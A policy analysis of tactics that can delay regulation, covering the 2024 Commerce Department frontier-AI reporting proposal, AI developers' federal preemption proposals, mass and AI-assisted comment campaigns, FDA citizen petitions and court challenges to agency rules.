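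The R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) explains that Atherley blamed unrealistic dates and the lack of consequences for the missed deadlines. If nobody has the legal right to sue over a missed deadline, Congress can only pass another law. When somebody can sue, some courts automatically order the agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as one factor among several, according to Sylvester (2024). Given this record, the 180-day deadlines in the pending FRONTIER Act are more likely to be missed than met.

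### The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal

The closest the federal government has come to a binding rule for frontier developers is a reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department in October 2023 to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. BIS sent them a mandatory survey 88 days later, then began writing a rule to require regular reports.

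Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to do the same. BIS would then send questions about security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies would have 30 days to answer.

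BIS estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $67,000 a year at $200 an hour. A $3 million lawsuit would have to delay the rule for about 45 years to save a company that much, so the paperwork alone gave no company a reason to stall. A company could still have worried that the information, which BIS called "extremely sensitive", would leak, or that stricter rules would come later.

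The comment period lasted 30 days, half of what the 1993 executive order recommends for most rules. On the last day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, asked BIS to require reports once a year rather than every quarter. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), submitted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, instead asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers and a registry of chips. BIS would have needed time to answer both requests, but neither looks like a delay tactic, because each group would have wanted its change even if it caused no delay.

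Lack of time was a much bigger problem. Comments closed 101 days before the new president took office. BIS had classed the rule as significant, so the final version would normally have gone back to OIRA for review. A typical review would have left BIS about 26 of those 101 days to read the comments and write the final text. Agencies also usually allow at least 30 days between publishing a final rule and its taking effect, so BIS would have had to publish this one by 21 December for it to be in force by 20 January 2025. That was 71 days after comments closed, slightly less time than a typical OIRA review takes.

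On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. He also froze unfinished rules, including published rules that had not yet taken effect, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation explains in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. Days later he signed a second order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

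The proposal was still under "Final Rule Stage" in the regulatory agenda that Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced that September. Agencies use that heading for final rules "or other final actions" that they expect within a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. The listing therefore did not commit the agency to finishing the rule. The AGORA database's entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still lists it as proposed.

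This rule could have failed without any outsider trying to delay it. The Biden administration took more than ten months to propose it, which left too little time for ordinary procedure. Companies may have lobbied against it in private. ARI reported that some Republicans in Congress also called collecting this information a flawed use of the Defense Production Act, the rule's legal basis. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, so opponents could simply wait for the election.

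The Trump administration later turned to voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 provides for government review of certain frontier models for up to 30 days and expressly creates no mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, the government gained some control over developers without the delay of rulemaking, but also without public comment.

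### What AI developers gain and lose from delay

Some developers have taken positions that would gain them time. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Congress was not close to passing a law at the time. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws and preempt the states.

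Khan (2026) analyzes the blueprint closely in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, and warns that preemption could take effect long before the federal replacement works. The replacement would depend on evaluation methods and qualified auditors that don't yet exist. Khan notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still hadn't settled the definition of a reportable incident. A similar gap in AI law would free developers from state duties for years without a lawsuit.

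The same blueprint also contains evidence that OpenAI does not want delay. OpenAI asked for a mandatory evaluation before release, which is more than the administration's voluntary scheme requires. Under its proposal, however, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. The developer would therefore have little reason to help a slow evaluator work faster.

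Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, shortly before California's legislature passed it. Its federal proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse releases that fail safety tests. A slow agency could then hold up Anthropic's products, so this would be an odd proposal from a company that wanted to stall regulation. The proposal could still be self-interested. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth for startups that try to reach the frontier, and stricter tests could have the same effect. But a company that wants a rule because it burdens competitors has no reason to delay it.

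Other public support is weaker evidence. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon joined a coalition of more than 45 groups that asked Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models and develops best practices, permanent by law. They risked little by supporting the institute, because it had no power to bind them. A company can also endorse a bill in public while its trade association lobbies against it. Developers also differ from one another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone to court over state AI laws that others have accepted.

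Developers' position on when preemption takes effect would be more revealing. A developer that wants a single national set of rules loses nothing if state laws lapse only once the federal duties are in force, but one that wants to delay regulation would have a reason to insist that preemption come first, because that would leave a period with neither in force.

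## Flooding an agency with comments

Commenting is the cheapest way to make work for an agency that has proposed a rule. Anyone may comment for free, and agency staff have to deal with whatever arrives. Wagner (2010) points out in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that US administrative law puts no limit on the length, quality or technicality of comments.

There are two ways to flood an agency. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation gets thousands or even millions of people to send the same message, or small variations on it. In a technical flood, a few companies or trade associations send long submissions full of data, studies and legal arguments. Mass campaigns get more publicity, but technical submissions usually create more work for the agency, because it has to answer arguments no matter how many people make them.

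### The duty to answer

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal rulemaking, requires agencies to consider comments and to publish a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose. Courts have since expanded this into a duty to answer significant comments in detail. In 1977, a federal appeals court overturned a Food and Drug Administration rule on whitefish, partly because the agency hadn't answered an important technical comment. But another appeals court held in 2000 that an agency must respond only to comments that could challenge a fundamental premise of its rule.

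The agency's workload depends mostly on how many different significant points the comments raise. If a million people send the same letter, the agency can answer them all in one good paragraph. A 400-page submission from a trade association might contain thirty separate objections, each of which needs both an engineer and a lawyer to answer.

Agencies also tend to answer more than the law requires. Wagner reports that the EPA typically writes more than a hundred pages of responses even for a minor rule, and wrote thousands for one major rule. The extra length is rational because courts have overturned rules for explaining too little, while Wagner found no case of a court rejecting a rule because its explanation was too long.

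### What a missing answer can cost

In 2015 the EPA tightened its limit on ground-level ozone, a pollutant that drifts across state borders. Each state then had to submit a plan that, among other things, kept its emissions from causing violations downwind. In 2022 the EPA moved to reject the plans of 23 states and proposed a single federal plan to replace them. It set the pollution controls at the point beyond which more spending would bring very little improvement, and it calculated that point assuming that all 23 states would take part.

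Commenters warned that the EPA's rejections might not survive in court, and that if some states dropped out, the agency would have to redo its analysis. When the EPA issued the final plan in 2023, it added a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states, but didn't explain why the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states. Courts later suspended the rejections for 12 of the states, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions the EPA had planned to address.

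In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan for the states and companies challenging it until their case was over. The EPA argued that its clause showed it had considered the problem, but Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA had published a fuller explanation after the Court heard the case, but the Clean Air Act bars courts from considering reasons an agency gives after issuing a rule. The dissenting justices thought that the commenters hadn't clearly raised the problem, and that the EPA's method didn't appear to depend on the number of states.

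The industry comment that the majority quoted makes its point on two pages, and no flood of comments was needed to get this result. But the case shows why a flood could help an opponent. A single inadequate answer can be enough to get a rule suspended, and an agency is more likely to give one if it has hundreds of points to answer. The majority also held that an objection counts if the agency had notice of its substance, so a commenter doesn't need to make it prominent. But under the ruling, the EPA didn't have to analyse every possible combination of states.

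Suppose an agency mishandles one in every hundred significant points raised in comments. If a rule attracts 22 such points, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.99²², or about 20 percent. With 200 points, it rises to 87 percent. Most bad answers wouldn't lead to a stay because courts usually defer to the EPA on technical rules, as Wagner notes. But the agency can't tell in advance which answer will matter, so it has a reason to spend time on all of them.

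### Who runs mass campaigns, and what they achieve

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The agency received almost 22 million comments by the deadline and another three million afterwards, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article based on a study for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Only about 6 percent of the comments were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. New York's attorney general concluded that 9.3 million comments used false identities, and that one person had submitted more than seven million of those.

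Six percent of 22 million is still about 1.3 million unique comments. One person working full time would need more than ten years to read them at one minute each. But comments with different wording can make the same point, so the number of separate arguments must have been far smaller.

The flood didn't hold up the repeal for long, if at all. The FCC proposed it in May 2017 and adopted it in December, three and a half months after comments closed. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but told the FCC to reconsider three issues it had handled inadequately, including public safety, which local officials had raised. The number of comments made no obvious difference to the ruling.

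Most mass campaigns come from groups that want more regulation. For *Public Pressure*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord matched millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 to the campaigns behind them, using the kind of text comparison that detects plagiarism. One hundred organisations mobilised more than 80 percent of the comments, and most of those organisations were public interest groups that lobbied in the same coalitions. Campaigns by private interests posing as grassroots movements were rare, and almost all of them responded to a large public interest campaign. Most commenters supported the rules that agencies proposed under President Obama and opposed those proposed under President Trump.

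Mass comment campaigns are an unlikely way to delay a new safety rule, because the groups best able to run them would usually want the rule. These groups would have more reason to delay a repeal, especially if an election might bring in an administration that would keep the rule.

Mass comments also seem to have little influence on what agencies decide. Judge-Lord reports a 2020 finding by Steven Balla and colleagues that form letters are cited less often than comments by lawyers and other professionals, and are less associated with changes in policy. That is consistent with the duty to answer, since a form letter rarely contains a technical point that a court would fault the agency for not answering. But Judge-Lord argues that groups often use form letters to attract attention and build support for later fights.

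### Technical overload

Wagner calls the use of excessive information to gain control over a rule "information capture". An agency has to consider everything it receives, so a well-funded party can wear down the agency's staff and its own opponents with more detail than they can process. Smaller groups drop out because they lack the resources to keep reading, leaving nobody to point out which details don't matter. Wagner adds that this can happen unintentionally. A company that sends everything it knows, to protect its right to raise any of it in court, creates the same burden as one that wants to slow the agency down.

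The best data come from Wagner, Barnes and Peters's *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. On average, a rule received 39 comments, 35 from industry and 2.4 from public interest groups, which commented on fewer than half of the rules. The comments on a typical rule raised 22 significant issues, and the EPA changed the rule in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rules.

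Rules that received more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. Wagner and colleagues saw no level at which the changes stopped increasing. But the number of comments may not have caused the changes, because a badly drafted or expensive rule would attract more comments and also need more correction. The students who classified each change as weakening or strengthening the rule couldn't reliably tell large changes from small ones, and they often disagreed about some of the categories.

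Thirty-nine comments is not many, and industry's main contact with the EPA came before the agency proposed anything. The EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outsiders while drafting each rule, and fewer than one of these was with a public interest group. About half of the contacts came from the EPA's own formal requests for information. The agency needed the companies' knowledge of their own plants, and it wanted to find problems early because courts can make it restart the comment process if it changes a rule too much after proposing it.

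A federal rule on frontier AI would probably follow this pattern. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies, and those companies know far more than any official about how their models behave. Advocacy groups could run a mass campaign, and they know more about AI than most groups knew about factory emissions. But the agency would still have to ask the developers for most of the facts, probably before any public comment period began.

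### Whether flooding lengthens rulemaking

Richard Revesz, who then headed OIRA, wrote in November 2024 that handling mass comments takes time and resources and "can delay the issuance of final rules", but he gave no estimate of the delay. He also described a tool for removing duplicates that had helped one agency reduce 300,000 comments on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones.

By a rough estimate, that could save more than a year. If each comment takes five minutes to read, ten full-time staff would need about fifteen months to read 300,000 comments but only six weeks to read 30,000. An agency with good software might therefore lose a few weeks to a mass campaign, while one without it could lose a year or more unless it hired extra readers or read only a sample. The FCC's quick repeal suggests that an agency that wants to finish will find a way.

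Technical comments probably cause longer delays, but the evidence is indirect. Wagner and colleagues measured what comments changed, and didn't test whether rules with more comments took longer. The EPA took an average of eighteen months to finish these rules after proposing them, but comments can't have caused all of that time, since the agency also had to hold the comment period and often get through White House review. Those eighteen months were also little more than a quarter of the total time the rules took.

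Any larger effect would have to come from the years before the proposal. Wagner describes companies sending agencies a continuous barrage of letters, calls and meetings over the life of a rule. But 178 contacts over nearly four years is only about one a week. The burden may have been heavier than that sounds, because a single letter can run to hundreds of pages and the staff were working on several rules at once. Yet the EPA might have needed even longer without the companies' information.

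Public interest groups pushed the EPA to move faster. According to Jotwell's review of the study, the agency issued 73 percent of the rules after one of these groups had won a court order setting a deadline. The groups had little influence on the rules' content but a lot on their timing. Without this pressure, the rules would probably have taken longer than their average of five and a half years.

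The effect of technical comments on a rule's content is much better documented than their effect on its timing. A company that comments on a rule usually wants a weaker rule, and would send the same objections even if the agency could answer them overnight. So most technical comments aren't a delay tactic, even when they take months to answer. A company that divides one objection among ten submissions, or sends a thousand pages of data without explaining why they matter, is more likely to be trying to delay the rule.

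### Comments written with AI

AI can make both kinds of flood cheaper. The best-known case so far involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California. The district spent nearly two years preparing two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected them 7 to 5.

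The Los Angeles Times later found that more than 20,000 comments against the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The district usually receives only a handful of comments on an item, according to the investigation, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The newspaper couldn't establish how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick sells software that helps write individual letters instead of form letters, but the district never concluded that AI had written these comments.

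Some of the comments were probably sent under the names of people who hadn't written them. The district contacted about 175 of the people whose names were on the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of those hadn't sent anything. This is weak evidence about 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and people whose names had been misused may have been especially likely to reply.

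People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The board was also under pressure from nearly 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign. The local federal prosecutor had threatened to sue as well. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* described the vote at the time as a decision to consider more alternatives, so the board may have delayed the rules rather than rejected them permanently. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that environmental and health advocates have since asked state and local officials to investigate.

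The board's members are elected or appointed, and they could reasonably read 20,000 emails as a sign of what residents wanted. A federal agency has less freedom to do this because it has to justify a rule by the evidence and the purposes of its statute. Fake comments are therefore probably more dangerous to rules that depend on a vote. Three US states passed their frontier AI laws through their legislatures, so an AI-assisted campaign against the next such law would be more likely to target legislators than an agency's docket.

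The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, found little AI-written text in two ordinary technical proceedings at the FCC, one on telephone networks and the other on satellites. For *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, its researchers ran all 144 comments through a program that detects AI-written text. The program classified 131 of them, or 91 percent, as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and it detected traces of AI in the other eleven. In one satellite company's filing, the company's own arguments scored as human and the more formulaic passages as AI, as if lawyers had used AI in place of a template.

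The test was small, and detectors make mistakes. It also covered proceedings that attracted mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which had little reason to fake public support. AI systems have improved quickly, so the result is a less reliable guide to what lawyers do now.

"Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments", a 2022 law review article, did not treat such comments as a crisis. It drew on interviews with staff at four agencies with busy dockets and reported no evidence of widespread harm. But it was written before ChatGPT was released, when computer-generated comments were mostly copies or simple variations, which software can recognise. An AI system could now write a different letter for each supporter, or search a 300-page proposal for a hundred separate weaknesses. If those weaknesses are real, the agency has to answer them, even if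 an AI found them.

### Remedies, and the people they could shut out

Grouping duplicate comments is the safest remedy because it saves reading time without excluding anybody. Software groups identical and near-identical comments, and staff read one from each group. The main risk is that somebody adds an important paragraph to a form letter and staff miss it because the software grouped it with the rest. Staff can reduce that risk by reading whatever senders add to the standard text.

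Agencies could make more use of AI to sort comments by argument and draft replies. If AI makes it easy to raise a hundred objections, it should also make them easier to answer. But a commenter loses nothing by sending a bad objection, while an agency that overlooks a good one may lose its rule in court. Staff would therefore have to check the AI's sorting, and that checking may become the slowest part of the process.

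Congress is considering a narrower remedy. In July 2026 Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). As introduced, the bill would require agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. They would also have to label mass comments, and could post a single sample online with a count of how many people had sent it. The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 reports that the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour.

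The bill would tidy dockets but wouldn't save agencies much reading. It expressly leaves unchanged how agencies consider mass comments when writing a rule. Its definition of a mass comment covers only identical or "substantively identical" messages, so a campaign that used AI to give each supporter a different argument could fall outside it. Checking that a sender is human also wouldn't catch a person who submits comments in other people's names.

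Checking identity would deal with that, but it could exclude far more people. If the South Coast district had discarded every comment that its author didn't confirm, it would have thrown out about 173 of the 175 it checked, including any from real residents who ignored the email. People may also stay silent because they worry that their personal data will leak. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant quoted by Planning Magazine, suggests asking only for a postal code. That would be easy for residents, but it wouldn't have stopped the South Coast campaign, whose organisers had a database of more than half a million people in the region.

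A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would let public bodies ignore AI-generated feedback. AI can fake a resident's opinion, but it can also help a resident express one. Revesz pointed out that it might help people new to rulemaking draft comments. An agency that rejects comments because they look AI-written would hurt those people most, while an experienced law firm could easily edit its text to avoid detection.

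These measures would do little about technical floods, in which the senders are real, use their own names and often make valid points. Wagner proposes making participants condense their material before submitting it. Courts could also defer more to an agency when many different groups had taken part in the rulemaking, and less when one side had dominated, which would make it less useful for companies to drive other groups out. A length limit would be simpler, but a company with fifty honest objections would have to leave some out, and the agency could miss a real flaw in its rule. A limit also wouldn't have saved the EPA's ozone plan, because the objection that stopped it was only two pages long.

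## Petitions that oblige an agency to answer

Companies can comment on a rule only after an agency has proposed it, but they can file a petition at any time. A citizen petition is a formal request that an agency act or refrain from acting, and the agency must answer it. Most petitions cause no delay because officials can continue other work while they consider a reply, but a petition can delay another decision if officials choose to answer the petition first.

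Researchers have measured this best at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a brand-name drug must first show the FDA that the body absorbs the copy in the same way as the original (bioequivalence). The brand-name drug's maker can petition the FDA to require more tests before approving any copy. The agency doesn't have to answer the petition before it approves the generic, but officials are reluctant to go ahead while a safety warning is unresolved. Scientists from several disciplines and the agency's lawyers may have to study the petition, and the brand-name drug faces no generic competition while they do.

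Those months are valuable because a brand loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share within a year of the first generic's arrival, according to *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Wander, 2012). Suppose a drug sells $1 billion a year and generics would take half its sales during their first five months. A 150-day delay would then protect about $205 million in sales. If the petition costs $500,000 to prepare, filing it pays even with only about a one in 400 chance of causing that delay.

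### Who petitions, and how often the FDA agrees

Carrier and Wander searched the federal government's online dockets for every petition about a human drug filed between 2001 and 2010 and found 258. Brand-name companies filed 68 percent of them, generic companies 22 percent, and others, such as universities and doctors, 10 percent. Most of the brands' petitions (78 percent) targeted generics. The FDA denied 81 percent of the 161 petitions that had a clear outcome.

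In 51 cases the FDA granted part of a petition and denied the rest, but the grant often changed nothing because the agency already required the test in question. Carrier and Wander separately judged the outcome of each of these decisions and agreed on 47. They counted 23 as denials in effect and 12 as grants, and left out the other 16. They also couldn't find the FDA's response to 81 petitions, nearly a third of the total.

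In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) studied petitions filed from 2011 to 2015 against pending generic applications, the type most likely to cause delay. Brand-name drug companies filed 92 percent of them, and the FDA denied 92 percent. The denial rate was 98 percent for petitions filed within six months of the expiration of the brand's patent or other exclusive right. Bayer filed one petition the day before its patent on a contraceptive device expired. The FDA granted none of the petitions it decided on the same day it approved the generic, but that figure means little, because the agency would be unlikely to approve a drug on the day it accepted an argument against approval.

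A petition's timing is better evidence of a delay tactic than its failure, because a company can lose a petition it sincerely believed in. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,790 petitions on all subjects filed with the FDA between 2000 and 2012 and identified 249 that could have delayed a generic drug. The number of such petitions rose from two in 2000 to 28 in 2012, and their share of all petitions rose from 4 to 20 percent.

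Feldman and colleagues then matched petitions to the generic applications they probably affected. Of the 158 petitions for which they had approval dates, 21 percent arrived in the last six months before approval and 38 percent in the last year. Reviews of the matched generics took a little over four years on average, so if petitions had arrived evenly, only about one in eight would have come in the last six months. The matching relied on public records of approved drugs, so it could miss applications that companies abandoned after long delays.

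A brand may have an innocent reason for petitioning late, since the FDA doesn't publish pending generic applications and the brand may not know what tests its rival has run. But Carrier and Wander quote the FDA's complaint that many petitions contained data the petitioner had well before filing. The agency also found that half of the petitions filed between 2004 and 2006 to block generics raised bioequivalence issues long after the applicants had done the relevant studies.

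One generic drug company used a petition to try to keep out another. In November 2007 Mutual Pharmaceuticals, which already sold a generic version of the blood pressure drug felodipine, asked the FDA to approve no more versions until the agency had decided whether labels should warn about Seville orange juice. Mutual certified that it had learned of the relevant study that month, but the FDA pointed out that the study dated from 2001. In April 2008 the FDA rejected nearly all of the petition and approved a rival version from Mylan on the same day.

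### How much delay followed

The three studies show who filed petitions, when, and how often they lost. They don't measure how long petitions delayed the average generic's arrival on the market, so estimates of delay come mostly from individual cases.

The clearest case is Wellbutrin XL, an antidepressant. By November 2005 the FDA had tentatively approved a generic from Anchen, which could not sell it because of a patent lawsuit. Biovail, the brand's maker, then filed a petition asking for more studies. A court ruled on 1 August 2006 that Anchen had not infringed the patent, which left the petition as the only obstacle. On 14 December the FDA answered the petition, rejected its substance and approved the generic.

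Carrier and Wander put the delay at 133 days and the cost to consumers at $600 million. Their estimate of the delay is convincing, but $600 million is the drug's total sales during that time, and patients would still have paid something for a generic. They also cite an estimate of $37 million for each month of delay, which comes to about $160 million over the 133 days. Feldman wrote in *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour 'Citizen Petitions'* (2020) that nobody had yet calculated what such delays cost society.

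Carrier and Wander's figure for the sleeping pill Ambien CR is weaker. They count all 1,225 days the FDA took to answer a petition from Sanofi-Aventis as delay, at a cost of $3.1 billion. But when the petition arrived, the generic's application was only 17 months old and the FDA had not acted on the application. A review of average length would have ended in early 2010, and the FDA approved the generic that December. The petition may therefore have added less than a year of delay, although the average itself probably includes some delay from petitions.

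The upper limit is even lower for felodipine. Mutual's petition was pending for 140 days, and Mylan got its approval just over a year after applying.

A series of filings can last much longer. ViroPharma, later part of Shire, petitioned the FDA in March 2006 over generic versions of Vancocin, which treats a dangerous gut infection. It made 43 submissions to the agency, 24 of them connected to that petition. The FDA rejected the petition and approved generics in April 2012. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Shire ViroPharma, alleging that the filings were meritless, lacked supporting clinical data and had cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars.

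The FTC lost without a trial on whether the petitions were a sham. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019 because the FTC had used a power that covers only current or imminent violations, and ViroPharma's campaign had ended years earlier. Even a prompt lawsuit would have been difficult, because the constitutional right to petition the government generally protects companies' petitions from competition law, and the exception for sham petitions is very narrow.

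### Section 505(q) and the delay that remains

In 2007 Congress added section 505(q) to the federal drug law, requiring the FDA to give a final answer to any petition about a pending generic application within 180 days. Congress cut the deadline to 150 days in 2012. The agency may not delay approval of the application because of the petition unless it decides that a delay is "necessary to protect the public health". Petitioners must certify that they did not hold the petition back. The FDA can dismiss a petition without a full review only if the petition's main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

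By 2018 the FDA had never used that power, according to Carrier's *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018). The agency has called the standard "extremely difficult to meet". Because a company that wants to delay a rival can usually find one credible scientific question to raise, the FDA has to answer the petition whatever the motive.

At first the reform did not seem to discourage petitions. Carrier and Wander found that brands' petitions against generics rose 68 percent, from about 9 a year in the three years before the reform to 16 a year in the three years after, counting only petitions for which they had found the FDA's response. When they counted all such petitions, the number rose by a third, from 15 a year to 20. Feldman and colleagues found that the share of petitions filed in the last year before approval rose to 46 percent after the reform. But, as they partly acknowledge,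 a faster answer would by itself shorten the time between petition and approval.

The number of petitions the FDA resolved under section 505(q) has since fallen from 28 in the 2017 fiscal year to three in 2023, according to the agency's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. It received four in 2023. The FDA suggests that the fall may be partly due to its 2019 guidance, in which it said it would refer petitions filed mainly for delay to the FTC. The guidance also explained which petitions the FDA counts under section 505(q), so some of the fall may come from how it counts them. Companies can avoid the section by petitioning before a generic maker has applied.

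Of the 265 petitions resolved by September 2023, the FDA denied 71 percent, granted 4 percent, and partially granted 22 percent; the rest were withdrawn. If the partial grants were empty as often as those in Carrier and Wander's sample, the effective denial rate was about 81 percent.

The FDA reports that these petitions cause almost no delay. It told Congress that they delayed ten approvals between 2008 and 2015. It reported one delay of 28 days for 2016 and, after a correction on its *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* page, none for 2017. It counted none of its 841 approvals in fiscal year 2023 as delayed.

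Carrier objects to the way the FDA counts delays. If the agency answers a petition within 150 days, it records no delay, even if its reviewers would have finished with the generic sooner without the petition. He also points out that the FDA often decides a petition and approves the generic on the same day. The petition may have delayed the approval, or the FDA may have held back its answer until the generic was ready anyway, to leave the brand less time to sue. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the FDA doesn't publish when each application would otherwise have been ready.

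The average review in Feldman and colleagues' sample lengthened slightly after 2007, from 15.8 quarters to 17. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the FDA's growing backlog of generic applications could also explain the increase. Most likely, the deadline ended delays of several years from a single petition, but petitions still delay some generics by weeks or a few months.

The deadline also forces the FDA to answer these petitions ahead of others, including some that raise more important safety concerns. The agency reports that it has met the deadline partly by taking staff off other work.

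### Extensions, reconsideration and requests for correction

Companies can also ask for a longer comment period. An agency is free to refuse, but opponents may later argue in court that they had too little time to comment. Agreeing usually adds weeks to the process, about seven in the case of OSHA's silica rule.

A petition for reconsideration asks an agency to reopen a decision. It doesn't normally suspend a finished rule, but some agencies may suspend one while they reconsider it. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must reconsider a rule if someone raises a central objection that they could not have raised during the comment period, and it may suspend the rule for up to three months. In June 2017 the EPA, under a new administration, used this power to suspend limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells. A federal appeals court struck down the suspension about a month later because industry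 had been able to raise its objections during the comment period. Reconsideration is therefore most useful to opponents who have the support of an agency's new leaders. FDA officials suspected that brand-name drug makers were combining reconsideration petitions with serial petitions to delay generic drugs.

The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, lets people ask an agency to correct published information that affects them. An AI developer could use it to dispute a government estimate of what its model can do. The request would take up staff time, but the agency could keep working on any related rule. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the act gives nobody an enforceable right to a correction. Agencies can also treat a request about a proposed rule as a comment and answer it with the other comments.

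### Where a petition could hold up AI regulation

Petitions can delay generic drugs because a rival can't sell its drug until the FDA approves it. Frontier AI developers in California don't need anyone's approval to release a model. A petition asking the state to change its rules would leave existing duties in force while officials considered it. The federal government's review scheme of June 2026 is voluntary, so delaying its reviews would not legally stop a release either.

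Petitions could delay licensing decisions. The pending FRONTIER Act provides for licensing independent verifiers, and a developer that wanted to postpone its audits could petition against each applicant, perhaps by alleging a conflict of interest. This would delay the audits only if the audit duty depended on a licensed verifier being available and the agency withheld licences until it had answered the petitions.

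If models themselves needed clearance, a petition against a competitor's model could be worth far more. Even a delay of 150 days, the FDA's shortened limit, could last most of the time until a developer's next release. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, a missed evaluation deadline would not hold up a release, so a rival would gain little by petitioning. Under Anthropic's proposal, a petition alleging a flaw in the safety tests might persuade officials to block the model while they checked the claim.

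Feldman and colleagues suggest approving a generic drug on schedule and dealing with the petition separately. That is fairly safe for drugs, because the brand-name version is already on the market with the same active ingredient. A new frontier model has no comparable track record, and a rival developer might be the first to notice a real danger in it. An AI regulator would therefore have a better reason than the FDA to resolve a petition before granting approval, which would make petitions more effective as a delay tactic.

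A company can also petition for a rule that would burden its rivals. A developer that already paid for expensive tests could ask New York's new AI office to require them of everyone. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019), a study of how agencies respond to petitions for new rules, notes that businesses could in theory use them to gain more control over what agencies work on. But such petitions can take years. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider in 2007. Petitions therefore work better for delaying a rival's licence, because the petitioner benefits during the wait, than for imposing a new duty on the rival, which doesn't help the petitioner until the agency finishes.

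## Court challenges to agency rules

Petitions work best before an agency makes a decision. Once it issues a final rule, opponents can sue, and lawsuits or the threat of them can cause delay in four ways. A court can stay the rule until the case is over. Without a stay, the case may still take years, and companies may put off spending money to comply with a rule that a court might strike down. If the agency loses, it may have to redo part of its work. An agency that expects a lawsuit may also spend extra months preparing for it, even if nobody sues.

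### How often opponents sue

Officials, journalists and scholars long repeated that 80 percent of the EPA's rules were challenged in court. In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. Ruckelshaus's former staff told Coglianese that it came from rough estimates.

Coglianese counted 1,568 rules that the EPA issued between 1987 and 1991 and 411 cases against the agency in the appeals courts, so opponents challenged at most about 26 percent of its rules. He also found that opponents had challenged 77 of 220 significant rules on air pollution and hazardous waste from 1980 to 1991, or 35 percent.

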